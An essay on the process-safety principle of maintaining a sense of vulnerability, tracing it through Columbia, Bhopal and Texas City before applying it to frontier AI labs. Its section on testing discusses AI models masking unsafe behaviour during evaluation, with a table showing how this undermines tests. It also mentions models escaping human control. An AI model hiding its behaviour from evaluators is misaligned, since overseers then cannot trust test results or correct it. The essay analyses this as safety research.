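# "Maintain a sense of vulnerability": a process-safety principle and its use in AI labs

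## What does the principle ask of an organisation, and where did it come from?

"Maintain a sense of vulnerability" is a principle of process safety, the engineering field concerned with preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases, rather than everyday workplace injuries. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, teaches it to companies that run dangerous plants. Under the principle, everyone in such a company should keep assuming that a catastrophe could happen there, however long the company has gone without one. The principle came out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and CCPS wrote it for refineries and chemical works. A newer question is whether it also suits frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The answer depends on exactly what the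 principle requires.

### What the principle asks

CCPS treats the sense of vulnerability as one part of safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation handles danger. CCPS's *Process Safety Culture* (2007), a one-page bulletin for plant workers, defines safety culture more briefly as "how the organization behaves when no one is watching". The bulletin also explains that a sense of vulnerability needs maintaining because catastrophes are rare, so people easily come to believe that nothing bad can happen. Then somebody lets a protective system lapse, or changes a procedure without working out what the change could do.

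A fuller definition is in CCPS's *Maintain a Sense of Vulnerability* (2018), a later issue of the same bulletin. Everyone in the plant knows the hazards of its materials and processes. Everyone looks for small signs of weakness that might come before something worse, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. And nobody lets a good record breed complacency. A company can train people in the first two habits. The third is odder, because it asks people to discount the evidence they have most of, their own uneventful days. CCPS does not want them frightened, though. The bulletin's phrase is "calm awareness". (The psychologist James Reason's "chronic unease" is a close relative.)

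The bulletin's longest example is the Titanic. People thought the ship unsinkable, so it sailed with 16 lifeboats where 64 had been planned, and its captain kept up a high speed through floating ice. The bulletin's example from the process industry is Bhopal, India, where a pesticide plant released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. Investigators found that several critical safety systems had not worked for some time. The scrubber and the flare tower, which were meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas, were out of service. The refrigeration for the storage tank was not running, and nobody had installed the pipe blinds, the plates that would have kept out the water that set off the accident. On a normal day the plant makes as much pesticide without this equipment, so only somebody who still expects a leak has much reason to maintain it.

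Experience can weaken a person's sense of vulnerability. H2tools (2025), a hydrogen-safety website, reproduces a case from CCPS's 2018 book on safety culture in which a young engineer is overseeing his first trial batch. An operator with 35 years' experience suggests skipping the inerting step, which removes the flammable atmosphere from the reactor, so that they can have coffee and doughnuts sooner. The engineer refuses. The operator presumably thought the step was optional because of his long record, but that record was little evidence of what a spark would do in a reactor full of flammable vapour.

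### How a shuttle accident became a rule for chemical plants

That book, *Essential Practices for Creating, Strengthening, and Sustaining Process Safety Culture*, covers the principle in section 2.5, as one of ten core principles. The principle is at least thirteen years older than the book and the fuller bulletin, which both appeared in 2018. CCPS included it in a 2005 tool kit as one of six lessons. The other five concern normalization of deviance (explained below), the priority of safety, risk assessment, open communication and learning. *Safety Culture*, a CCPS white paper in the same kit, lists it among eleven attributes of a sound culture drawn from CCPS's Risk Based Process Safety guidelines. The 2007 bulletin singled it out for plant workers.

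The introduction to CCPS's *Building Process Safety Culture ToolKit* describes a visit by members of a CCPS committee to NASA's Kennedy Space Center shortly before the loss of Columbia. They saw spotless housekeeping, detailed procedures that staff really used, and precise communication, and all agreed that the safety programme was exceptional. Although the visitors were professionals in accident prevention, the tour did not show them what was wrong at NASA.

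After the official investigators reported later in 2003, a CCPS group began meeting to see what the chemical and petroleum industries could learn. Almost at once, the group recognised the same pattern in those industries' earlier disasters: Bhopal, the Flixborough chemical plant in England (1974) and the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea (1988).

### The foam strike

This history comes mostly from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the official report. The shuttle's external tank held super-cold liquid fuel and oxygen, and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. NASA's original specification allowed the tank to shed almost no debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. But foam came off anyway, and after the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more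 than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had foreseen the debris. Foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist. The shuttles still landed, and with each landing NASA staff came to see the damage more as a repair job between flights.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam near the struts that join tank and orbiter. Foam had been lost from this spot on six earlier flights, but NASA had missed two of those losses and found them only when the board ordered a review of old film after the accident. CCPS's *Columbia Case History* (2005) incorrectly says that NASA was already aware of at least six.

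In the sixth loss, in October 2002, foam tore the insulation on one of the booster rockets. Shuttle managers declined to log it as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA had given that label to every earlier bipod loss it knew of. The managers instead asked for a study of the cause, and let its deadline slip until after the next two missions. At the review before the first of those missions, the manager responsible for the tank argued for flying on the grounds that foam had done no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights and that the chance of losing ramp foam was no higher or lower than before. The board remarked that he could as accurately have said the chance was just as high as before, which by the board's count was about one flight in ten.

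Participants at the review acknowledged that the foam was a danger by reclassifying it from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to an "accepted risk", but nobody altered the tank.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of bipod foam hit its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day. No camera had a clear view of the impact (one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens), so they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could try to take. The engineering side made three separate requests. In one, Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, wrote, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

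On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several colleagues whether anybody had a "requirement" for pictures. They knew of none, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it. One reason she gave, according to notes from the time, was that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody had studied whether that was true, and the board afterwards described a repair and a rescue that might have brought the crew home. On 1 February hot air entered through the hole in the wing and Columbia broke up, killing all seven aboard.

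The managers had formed their view before any analysis began, and the analysis did not change it. A computer model called Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. Engineers discounted the result because Crater had usually overestimated damage in tests, but those tests used pieces of three cubic inches or less, and this piece was about 400 times larger.

The shuttle programme treated past foam strikes as evidence that further strikes were safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), quoting another author, wrote that the programme turned "the experience of failure into the memory of success". H2tools' *Normalization of Ignorance* (2025) describes a chemical company that made the same mistake. Its earlier batches had produced large bursts of reaction heat without running out of control, and the company counted these near misses as successes instead of learning from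 them.

### Who has to prove what

The Debris Assessment Team needed pictures to show that Columbia's wing might be damaged, but managers wanted evidence of damage before they would ask for pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that in high-risk work "operations must be proved safe, rather than the other way around", and that NASA had inverted the burden of proof. Seventeen years earlier, investigators of the Challenger accident had found that NASA had also inverted it by requiring a contractor to show that a launch was unsafe.

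A sense of vulnerability matters in practice when evidence is missing, because managers then act on their default assumption. Those who assume that a catastrophe is possible will respond to a blurred film by getting a better one, while those who have stopped believing in the catastrophe will take the blur as a reason to carry on. In its presenter's notes for the tool kit, AIChE asks companies which assumption they tend to make, and whether it matters that the activity is profitable.

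Rocha and the analysts who asked for pictures had a sense of vulnerability, but the people at NASA who could order the pictures did not. A definition that begins with "everyone in the plant" therefore has to apply to the top of the organisation as well as the shop floor.

Budget and schedule pressure also contributed. The shuttle budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. Managers were working towards a fixed date for a space-station milestone, 19 February 2004, and a screen saver on NASA computers counted down to it. Arguably, people under that pressure would have found a reason to fly whatever they believed. Ham's e-mails give some support to both explanations. On 21 January she called the earlier case for flying with foam loss "lousy", yet according to the board her worry had already moved to the next launch. She seems to have thought that the argument was bad but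 the foam was harmless. CCPS makes vulnerability one of six lessons and puts schedule pressure under another, which fits this evidence better than a single-cause explanation would.

### How the lesson of Challenger faded

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger had once forced a sense of vulnerability on NASA. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, when hot gas burned through the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket. O-rings had been coming back damaged for years, and NASA and the manufacturer had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. When flights resumed in 1988, Richard Truly, who headed the space flight office, said that NASA would always have to treat the shuttle like a test programme.

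For a while it did. In December 1988 debris hit the shuttle Atlantis. On the second day of the flight, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander thought the underside looked as if a shotgun had blasted it. The debris had knocked off a whole tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie beneath the gap may have prevented a burn-through. Fourteen years later, when a debris strike was again found on the second day of a flight, managers declined to have the shuttle inspected.

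In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organisation. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied in May that the word "mature" smacked of "a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps", but NASA's leaders took Kraft's advice. AIChE uses the committee's phrase to date NASA's loss of its sense of vulnerability, because it shows that the people running the shuttle had come to see an experimental vehicle as a mature one in nine years. The shuttle's design had changed much less than the way they described it. The panel's protest is useful evidence because it was made eight years before the accident, without the benefit of hindsight.

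### Belief and practice

Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of Challenger. It is easy to confuse with a lost sense of vulnerability, which is a change in what people believe can happen and makes the slide in practice possible. Jones, Frank and colleagues write in the tool kit's self-examination guide that NASA first lost its sense of vulnerability and then came to accept events that the shuttle's design had ruled out.

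The foam history suggests that the influence also ran in the opposite direction. Each safe landing made foam look less dangerous, which made the next exception easier to grant, and the next landing then seemed to confirm that the exception had been justified. NASA had also waived the requirements for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle hazards that could each have destroyed the vehicle and crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

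Loss of the belief and a slide in practice can also occur separately. Staff who follow every rule but privately think the rules pointless have lost the belief, though their practice has not yet slipped. A crew that fears its reactor may still bypass an alarm because the night shift is short-staffed. An auditor can catch the bypassed alarm by comparing practice with a written standard, but the private opinion is harder to detect. Where an organisation has few fixed standards, there is also little to measure deviance against.

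### The self-examination questions

Jones and colleagues turned the principle into six groups of questions that a company can put to itself.

- Could a serious incident happen today, given how we actually operate, and when was our last near miss? Do we think that complying with safety rules guarantees that none will happen? A manager who answers "no" to the first and cannot date the second may run a superb plant, or may not be looking. The last part exposes people who take a passed audit for proof of safety.
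- Do people at all levels discuss disasters elsewhere in the industry, and does anyone act when the same weakness turns up here? This exposes the comfortable view that other companies' accidents are about other companies.
- Do risk analyses include credible major events, and do they always come out "unlikely"? Has anyone rejected a safeguard because "nothing like this has ever happened"? That reason appeals to the clean record and to nothing else, so finding it in the minutes is about as direct a sign of lost vulnerability as a company will get.
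- Do operators treat a critical alarm as a near miss, or as an ordinary instrument reading? If the latter, the plant is routinely running on its last margin. A companion question asks whether people believe that existing safety systems will stop every incident.
- Does maintenance on safety-critical equipment fall behind? On Piper Alpha, where 167 people died, managers knew that the fire-water system was corroded and that many of its nozzles were plugged, and the repairs were well behind schedule.
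- Are there times when people depart from procedure in the belief that nothing major will follow, and does the company tacitly reward those who take a risk and get away with it? This one exposes incentives. Someone who skips a step and finishes early looks efficient right up to the accident.

The third group also covers "double jeopardy", the habit of ignoring any accident that needs two independent failures. The arithmetic behind this habit is sound only if the failures are independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail together one time in ten thousand, but if the same neglect has worn out both, they can fail together nearly one time in a hundred. At Bhopal, at least three protective systems were out of action at once.

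Some of these questions are easier to dodge than others. Anyone can say that a serious incident is possible, and most people in a company that has heard of the principle will. Questions about maintenance backlogs, rejected safeguards and the date of the last near miss are harder to dodge because an outsider could check the answers against records.

Jones and colleagues warned that the questions summarise lessons from Columbia only, and that other organisations should not apply them automatically. They meant the questions "only as a starting point" for working out how far NASA's experience applies elsewhere. Several of the questions are written for an organisation with a plant's alarms, written procedures and maintenance logs, so one that has none of these would first have to decide what its equivalents are.

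## Why does a clean record mislead, and does staying uneasy help?

A company that follows the CCPS principle has to treat its years without an accident as weak evidence of safety. A short calculation shows roughly how weak that evidence is.

### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose that a plant runs the same risk of catastrophe, p, every year, and that one year's luck has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through n years without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Dangerous plants seldom manage long runs, so a long run counts against high values of p. By the usual statistical convention, we reject any p at which a run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is

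p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n for long runs.

| Years without an accident | Highest yearly risk still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

The 14% figure for 20 clean years is an upper limit on the yearly risk, not an estimate of it. Engineers may have excellent reasons to think the plant is far safer, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the record. To rule out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 from the record alone, the plant would need almost 3,000 clean years.

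Managers usually have some prior idea of the risk, so a Bayesian calculation fits their situation better. Suppose a manager thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. The chance of 20 clean years is 98% at the lower risk and 67% at the higher. A record of 20 clean years therefore justifies a little more confidence, lowering the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 41%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 153 clean years in total.

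The space shuttle offers a real example. Between the Challenger and Columbia accidents it flew 87 times without losing a crew. Counting both accidents, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate a run of 87 safe flights has about a 21% chance. People inside NASA could easily have taken the run as proof that the shuttle had become safer, when a vehicle that fails once in every 57 flights or so would produce one like it fairly often. (The rate comes from the same flights, so this is an illustration and not an independent test.)

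All these figures assume that the risk is constant and the years are independent, which isn't true of real plants. Pipes corrode and experienced people leave. If the risk is rising, the early clean years come from a time when the plant was safer, and the ceiling in the table is too low. A company that has replaced its worst equipment can fairly argue that the ceiling is too high.

### Counting the wrong accidents at Texas City

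A long safety record is even less help if it measures a different kind of risk. The standard example is BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit there pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Liquid escaped through a stack that had no flare to burn it, and the vapour exploded, probably when an idling truck backfired. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the disaster killed 15 people and injured 180.

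BP's managers had been watching the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. Most of these injuries are falls and other simple accidents, and BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the Texas City site reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. A senior safety executive later told investigators that BP's leaders had considered stepping in at the site but held off because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

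Other numbers were getting worse. Leaks and spills, which the industry calls losses of containment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same two years, the share of process-safety tasks finished on time fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible for those tasks said the decline began when BP dropped this measure from its bonus formula.

BP later set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). It also warned that time without a process accident is not necessarily a sign that all is well, and can contribute to complacency (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

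People at Texas City were afraid, though. In late 2004 the site's leader commissioned a safety-culture assessment from the Telos Group, whose consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among those "closest to the valve". Workers thought managers fussed about seat belts and neglected the big hazards. The managers accepted the findings in January 2005. They had also been showing supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work", but their proposed remedies mostly aimed to get workers to follow rules.

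BP's senior refining managers had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the site's leader got less than half of it restored. The worried people at NASA also lacked the authority to act. Texas City's managers were worried too, but largely about the kind of accident that shows up in an injury rate.

### Near misses that reassure people

Near misses should help, since they give a company information about disasters it has not had. Before 2005, the stack at Texas City had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the refinery's owners investigated at most two of them as safety incidents. The earlier formula applies to releases as well as years. Eight releases in a row without a catastrophe are compatible with a chance of up to 31% that the next one ends in catastrophe.

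People tend to judge a near miss much as they judge a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Although only luck separated the near miss from the failure, participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one. They rated the manager who failed significantly differently from both.

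In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, but the danger felt smaller to them. A table of upper bounds may therefore not cure complacency, because a manager could know the figures and still feel safe.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, looked for the same effect in a household decision. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes their first experiment, in which about 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk decided whether to insure a new house against flooding in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about near misses, a second heard of one the year before, and a third heard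 of near misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Occupational Health & Safety's summary of the research, *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), people who had experienced a near miss protected themselves less, and this held for professional risk experts as well as the general public. By contrast, *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, describes professionals as nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings.

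In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

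In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls reassuring near misses "resilient" and alarming ones "vulnerable". The names describe how people interpret an event, and the same event can often be interpreted either way. If a storm weakens just before landfall, a homeowner may conclude that the house can withstand storms, or that slightly stronger winds would have destroyed the roof. The wording of a refinery's incident log might matter in the same way, because "tower overfilled, no injuries" and "vapour cloud, no spark" could describe the same event.

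These experiments mostly used imagined situations, and people may behave differently in real ones. Dillon mentions a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Bertha, which missed the state, and Fran threatened it later that year. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. A false alarm differs somewhat from a near miss, but the result suggests that uneventful scares don't always make people careless.

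### Where chronic unease comes from

If luck reassures people by default, some organisations might do better because they resist that reassurance. Researchers at Berkeley began studying such organisations in the mid-1980s. Roberts, one of the researchers, writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started with US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations, which run a dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

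Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who soon joined the group, wrote in 1987 that reliability requires "a chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge". In *Enhancing Safety Performance*, Flin credits the term "chronic unease" to James Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. The term means a lasting wariness about risk, as opposed to the complacency that sets in when nothing goes wrong.

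In 2001 Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe made "preoccupation with failure" the first of five habits of reliable organisations. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a set of slides adapted from their book, quotes Reason's remark that people in such organisations "assume that each day will be a bad day". According to the slides, staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have not yet experienced, or worked out, every way the plant could fail.

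That closely resembles a sense of vulnerability, but CCPS doesn't seem to have taken its principle directly from this research. Berger, who was CCPS's director, mentions none of the high-reliability researchers in his account of how CCPS drew its six lessons from the Columbia board's report. CCPS may have picked up the idea second-hand from that report, since the board consulted high-reliability theory when it judged NASA. Or it may have reached the idea from disasters in its own industry.

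By 2007, people were certainly drawing on the two traditions together. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited Reason, Weick and CCPS in its Texas City report, and the Baker panel's warning that "people can forget to be afraid" closely resembles a phrase of Reason's. The refinery's process-safety manager had drawn on both even earlier, in an August 2004 presentation to plant managers, seven months before the explosion. It covered preoccupation with failure and warned that people lose urgency when accidents are rare.

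### Does unease prevent accidents?

For a long time nobody had pinned down what chronic unease consists of. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, searched for articles that used the term and found descriptions in only nine. They sorted these into five components:

- pessimism, or expecting failures
- a propensity to worry
- vigilance
- "requisite imagination", which is skill at anticipating what might go wrong
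- flexible thinking

Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector for *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*. Flexible thinking came up most often, followed by pessimism. The managers described unease as good for safety, mixed in its effects on teams, and bad for business and for themselves.

Neither study shows that unease prevents accidents. The 2014 paper shows how nine sets of authors used a phrase. The interviews show what managers believe about their own state of mind, but the interviewers had no accident figures to check the answers against and no comparison group of relaxed managers. The list of components also includes both flexible thinking and worry, so if managers who think flexibly have fewer accidents, the flexible thinking may be the reason and the worry may have no effect.

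Better evidence is hard to get because catastrophes are rare, which is also why a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose uneasy management halves a plant's yearly risk of catastrophe, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. To detect this difference by the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), a researcher would need about 23,500 plant-years of observation under uneasy managers and as many under complacent ones. Flin notes a similar difficulty with crew training for airline pilots, where accidents are too rare to provide enough outcome data.

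Researchers therefore study more common events instead. In 2014, Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared safety-culture surveys with performance measures at US nuclear plants. Plants with better survey scores tended to perform better. This is mildly encouraging, but the good performance may have caused the better scores, since staff at a well-run plant have good reason to praise its culture. The surveys also covered safety culture in general, and unease is only one part of that.

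Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research "selects on the dependent variable". Researchers choose organisations that they already regard as reliable and describe what those organisations do. Without unreliable organisations to compare, nobody can tell which habits matter. Roberts retells an army story, probably invented, in which one member of a gun crew always stands to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knows why until a veteran explains that he is holding the horses, which are no longer there. A researcher studying that crew might well have listed his stance as a reason for its success.

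Accident investigations supply some of the missing failures. In both the Columbia and Texas City cases, the people with the power to act had discounted the catastrophe that followed. But investigators also choose their cases by outcome, and they know there was an accident before they ask who was complacent. It would be more useful to study complacent organisations that had no accident, which nobody investigates, and uneasy ones that had one anyway. The front line at Texas City is at least a partial example of the second kind, and it suggests that unease does little good among people who cannot stop the plant.

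Measuring culture is also unreliable. The Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen compared a safety-culture survey of the Snorre A oil platform, taken before a serious gas blowout there in 2004, with the investigations that followed the blowout. The survey gave a favourable picture, but the investigators found serious failings. The Telos consultants did find the problems at Texas City, perhaps partly because they interviewed people at length as well as surveying them, and because the site's leader had asked for "brutal facts". Two cases are too few to show how often surveys miss such problems.

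### When watchfulness is not enough, or too much

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any attitude could make some technologies safe. In a system with many interacting parts and little slack between them, small faults can combine in unforeseen ways, too fast for anyone to step in. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* quotes him on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". High-reliability researchers hold that a well-designed organisation can make up for human frailty. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow.

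Perrow may be right about some accidents but not most. Space Insider's *Navigating Organizational Pressures Could Reduce Future Spaceflight Accidents, Study Suggests* reports a review of NASA's four major human-spaceflight accidents in which only Apollo 13 fitted his theory. At Texas City, managers knew before the restart that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. Someone who took the danger seriously could have had them repaired without any special foresight. Where Perrow is right, an uneasy manager's one remaining option is to decline to run the system.

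Flin proposes that unease helps managers only up to a point. Managers with too little ignore warnings, and managers with too much become anxious and decide badly. She bases this on an older theory of stress and decision-making, not on accident data, and adds that extreme anxiety may also be a sound response to a site whose risks are out of control. She leaves open whether companies can develop unease in managers, and suggests that the idea may be more useful for choosing managers than for training them. If so, that is a problem for the principle, which is meant to apply to everyone.

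Watchfulness can also become a paperwork exercise. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "high-reliability organisation" has become a marketing label, and Weick objected to the implication that a company could earn the title and then move on to other things. The Telos consultants warned of a "check the box" habit at Texas City, where people completed a safety form and stopped thinking about the hazard. Before the explosion, staff had checked off startup steps that nobody had carried out. They had also checked off an analysis of where to put the trailers, though it included no serious study of the hazard. They had considered whether the tower might overfill and marked it as not credible.

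## Does a principle made for chemical plants suit frontier AI labs?

Frontier AI labs are arguably in much the same position as the plants CCPS had in mind. The events labs worry about, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping human control, would be rare and very severe. No model has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. Labs also compete to release the most capable model first, so anyone who wants to delay a release has to argue against the lab's commercial interests. A lab that has released several models safely can easily take this as proof that its precautions work, much as NASA did when its shuttles survived foam strikes.

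### How the argument reached AI

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people should use AI in high-risk settings only where the organisation around it can become highly reliable. One of its examples is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm could cope with that many, but a lone officer with the same software in a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed. The paper is mostly about the organisations that use AI.

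*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes a story about an invented AI company whose chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for the next model. The other executives disagree and release it. A hacker then uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before, but fails, and the company fixes that one problem. When the officer asks to delay the following model, the chief executive answers that last time "it turned out to be fine". Terrorists later use that model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The story isn't evidence about real labs, but the chief executive makes a familiar mistake by counting a near miss as a success.

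More recent work is largely about which safety practices AI labs should borrow. A popular candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and researchers now write them for AI. As the Columbia investigators wanted, the burden is on proving that a system is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors also examine a lab's culture, to see whether staff look for hidden weaknesses before these cause incidents. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories for "a strong risk culture", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These proposals draw on safety engineering in general, and applying CCPS's specific principle to labs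 goes further than any of them.

### Unknown hazards

Staff at a chemical plant can look up how methyl isocyanate reacts with water. CCPS tells them to know the worst-case incident and which systems prevent it, but staff at an AI lab often can't know this. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that its behaviour can change again with further training, different prompts or new tools. Good performance can also hide flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues mention KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any amateur, in which researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

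A plant's routines are poorly suited to a lab that doesn't know what its models can do. Engineers can set a maximum level for a tower because they know what happens above it, and a checklist covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. Such a lab also can't fully meet the first part of CCPS's definition, a high awareness of the hazards. The principle still applies, though, because the lab's staff have more reason than a refinery crew to assume that their product could do something terrible. They would have to replace some of the fixed limits with a continued search for hazards.

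### New systems and old records

A refinery unit that has run for 20 years without an accident is still mostly the same unit, whereas a new AI model is a new system. Engineers in other fields are strict about when an old record counts as evidence of safety. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a standard that recommends, for the most safety-critical functions, a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience and detailed documentation of even minor changes. A popular chatbot could reach a million hours of use very quickly, but replacing its model within two years would cut that experience short and be much more than a minor change.

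*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for its use in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Growing capability makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety, because risk can rise steeply before any catastrophe occurs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab's risk of catastrophe doubles with every release, from 0.5% for its first model to 8% for its fifth. The lab would still have about an 85% chance of releasing all five without a catastrophe, and its sixth model would carry a risk of 16%.

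An earlier model's record provides some evidence about the next model, since the two often share training methods and safeguards. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out how to use this kind of evidence for self-driving cars. They treat the failure rates before and after a major update as two separate unknowns, and count the old record only as far as the assessor can justify a connection between them. They also note that a car can have a simple safety system, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods even if they can't verify the parts that learn. A lab whose safety depended mainly on something that simple could carry more of its record forward. Otherwise this difference makes the principle more important, because a lab's past record gives less reason for reassurance.

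### Accidents without precedent

A refinery manager can help staff learn from other companies' disasters by having them read about Texas City or Piper Alpha. Staff at an AI lab can't read an investigation of a catastrophe caused by a model escaping human control, because none has happened.

People can take an unprecedented danger seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first nuclear test, a Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and that the team was still debating the calculation on the day of the detonation. But the team could use physics to assess the danger, while AI developers have no theory nearly as good for predicting what a model will do.

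Unlike the others, this difference weakens the principle as well as the drills. A plant manager can point to past accidents to show that "it could happen here", but a lab has to rely on arguments, and reasonable people disagree about how convincing those are. The problem is worst for loss of control and milder for risks like hacking, where people already do the damage and the open question is how much a model would add.

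### Models that behave well in tests

Testing raises a problem for AI labs that chemical plants hardly have. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so a pass may itself be evidence of deception. The level gauge at Texas City also misled its operators, but its error did not depend on whether anyone was checking it.

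To see roughly how much this matters, suppose that a safe model always passes the test and that a lab thinks there is a 10% chance its new model is dangerous. The table gives the chance that a model that passes is dangerous, first if dangerous models never mask their behaviour, and then if half of them mask it well enough to pass any test of this kind.

| Share of unmasked dangerous models that the test catches | Remaining danger if none mask | Remaining danger if half mask |
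|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 5.3% |

If half of them mask, even a much better test of the same kind barely helps. The lab needs different evidence, perhaps from studying the model's internal workings, or tight limits on what the model can access. Masking therefore makes routine inspection less useful, but it also gives people another reason to stay wary after a good result.

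### Would the principle turn into theatre?

A lab could adopt all of this on paper without changing how it works. Kroll and colleagues think the lessons of past disasters apply to AI, which they consider much less exceptional than many people in the field suppose. But they warn against treating safety culture as something a company can install. Culture grows out of incentives and power, and without their support, safety documents become a formality. Appointing an official critic achieves little if colleagues know that the dissent is an exercise. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run destroyed it.

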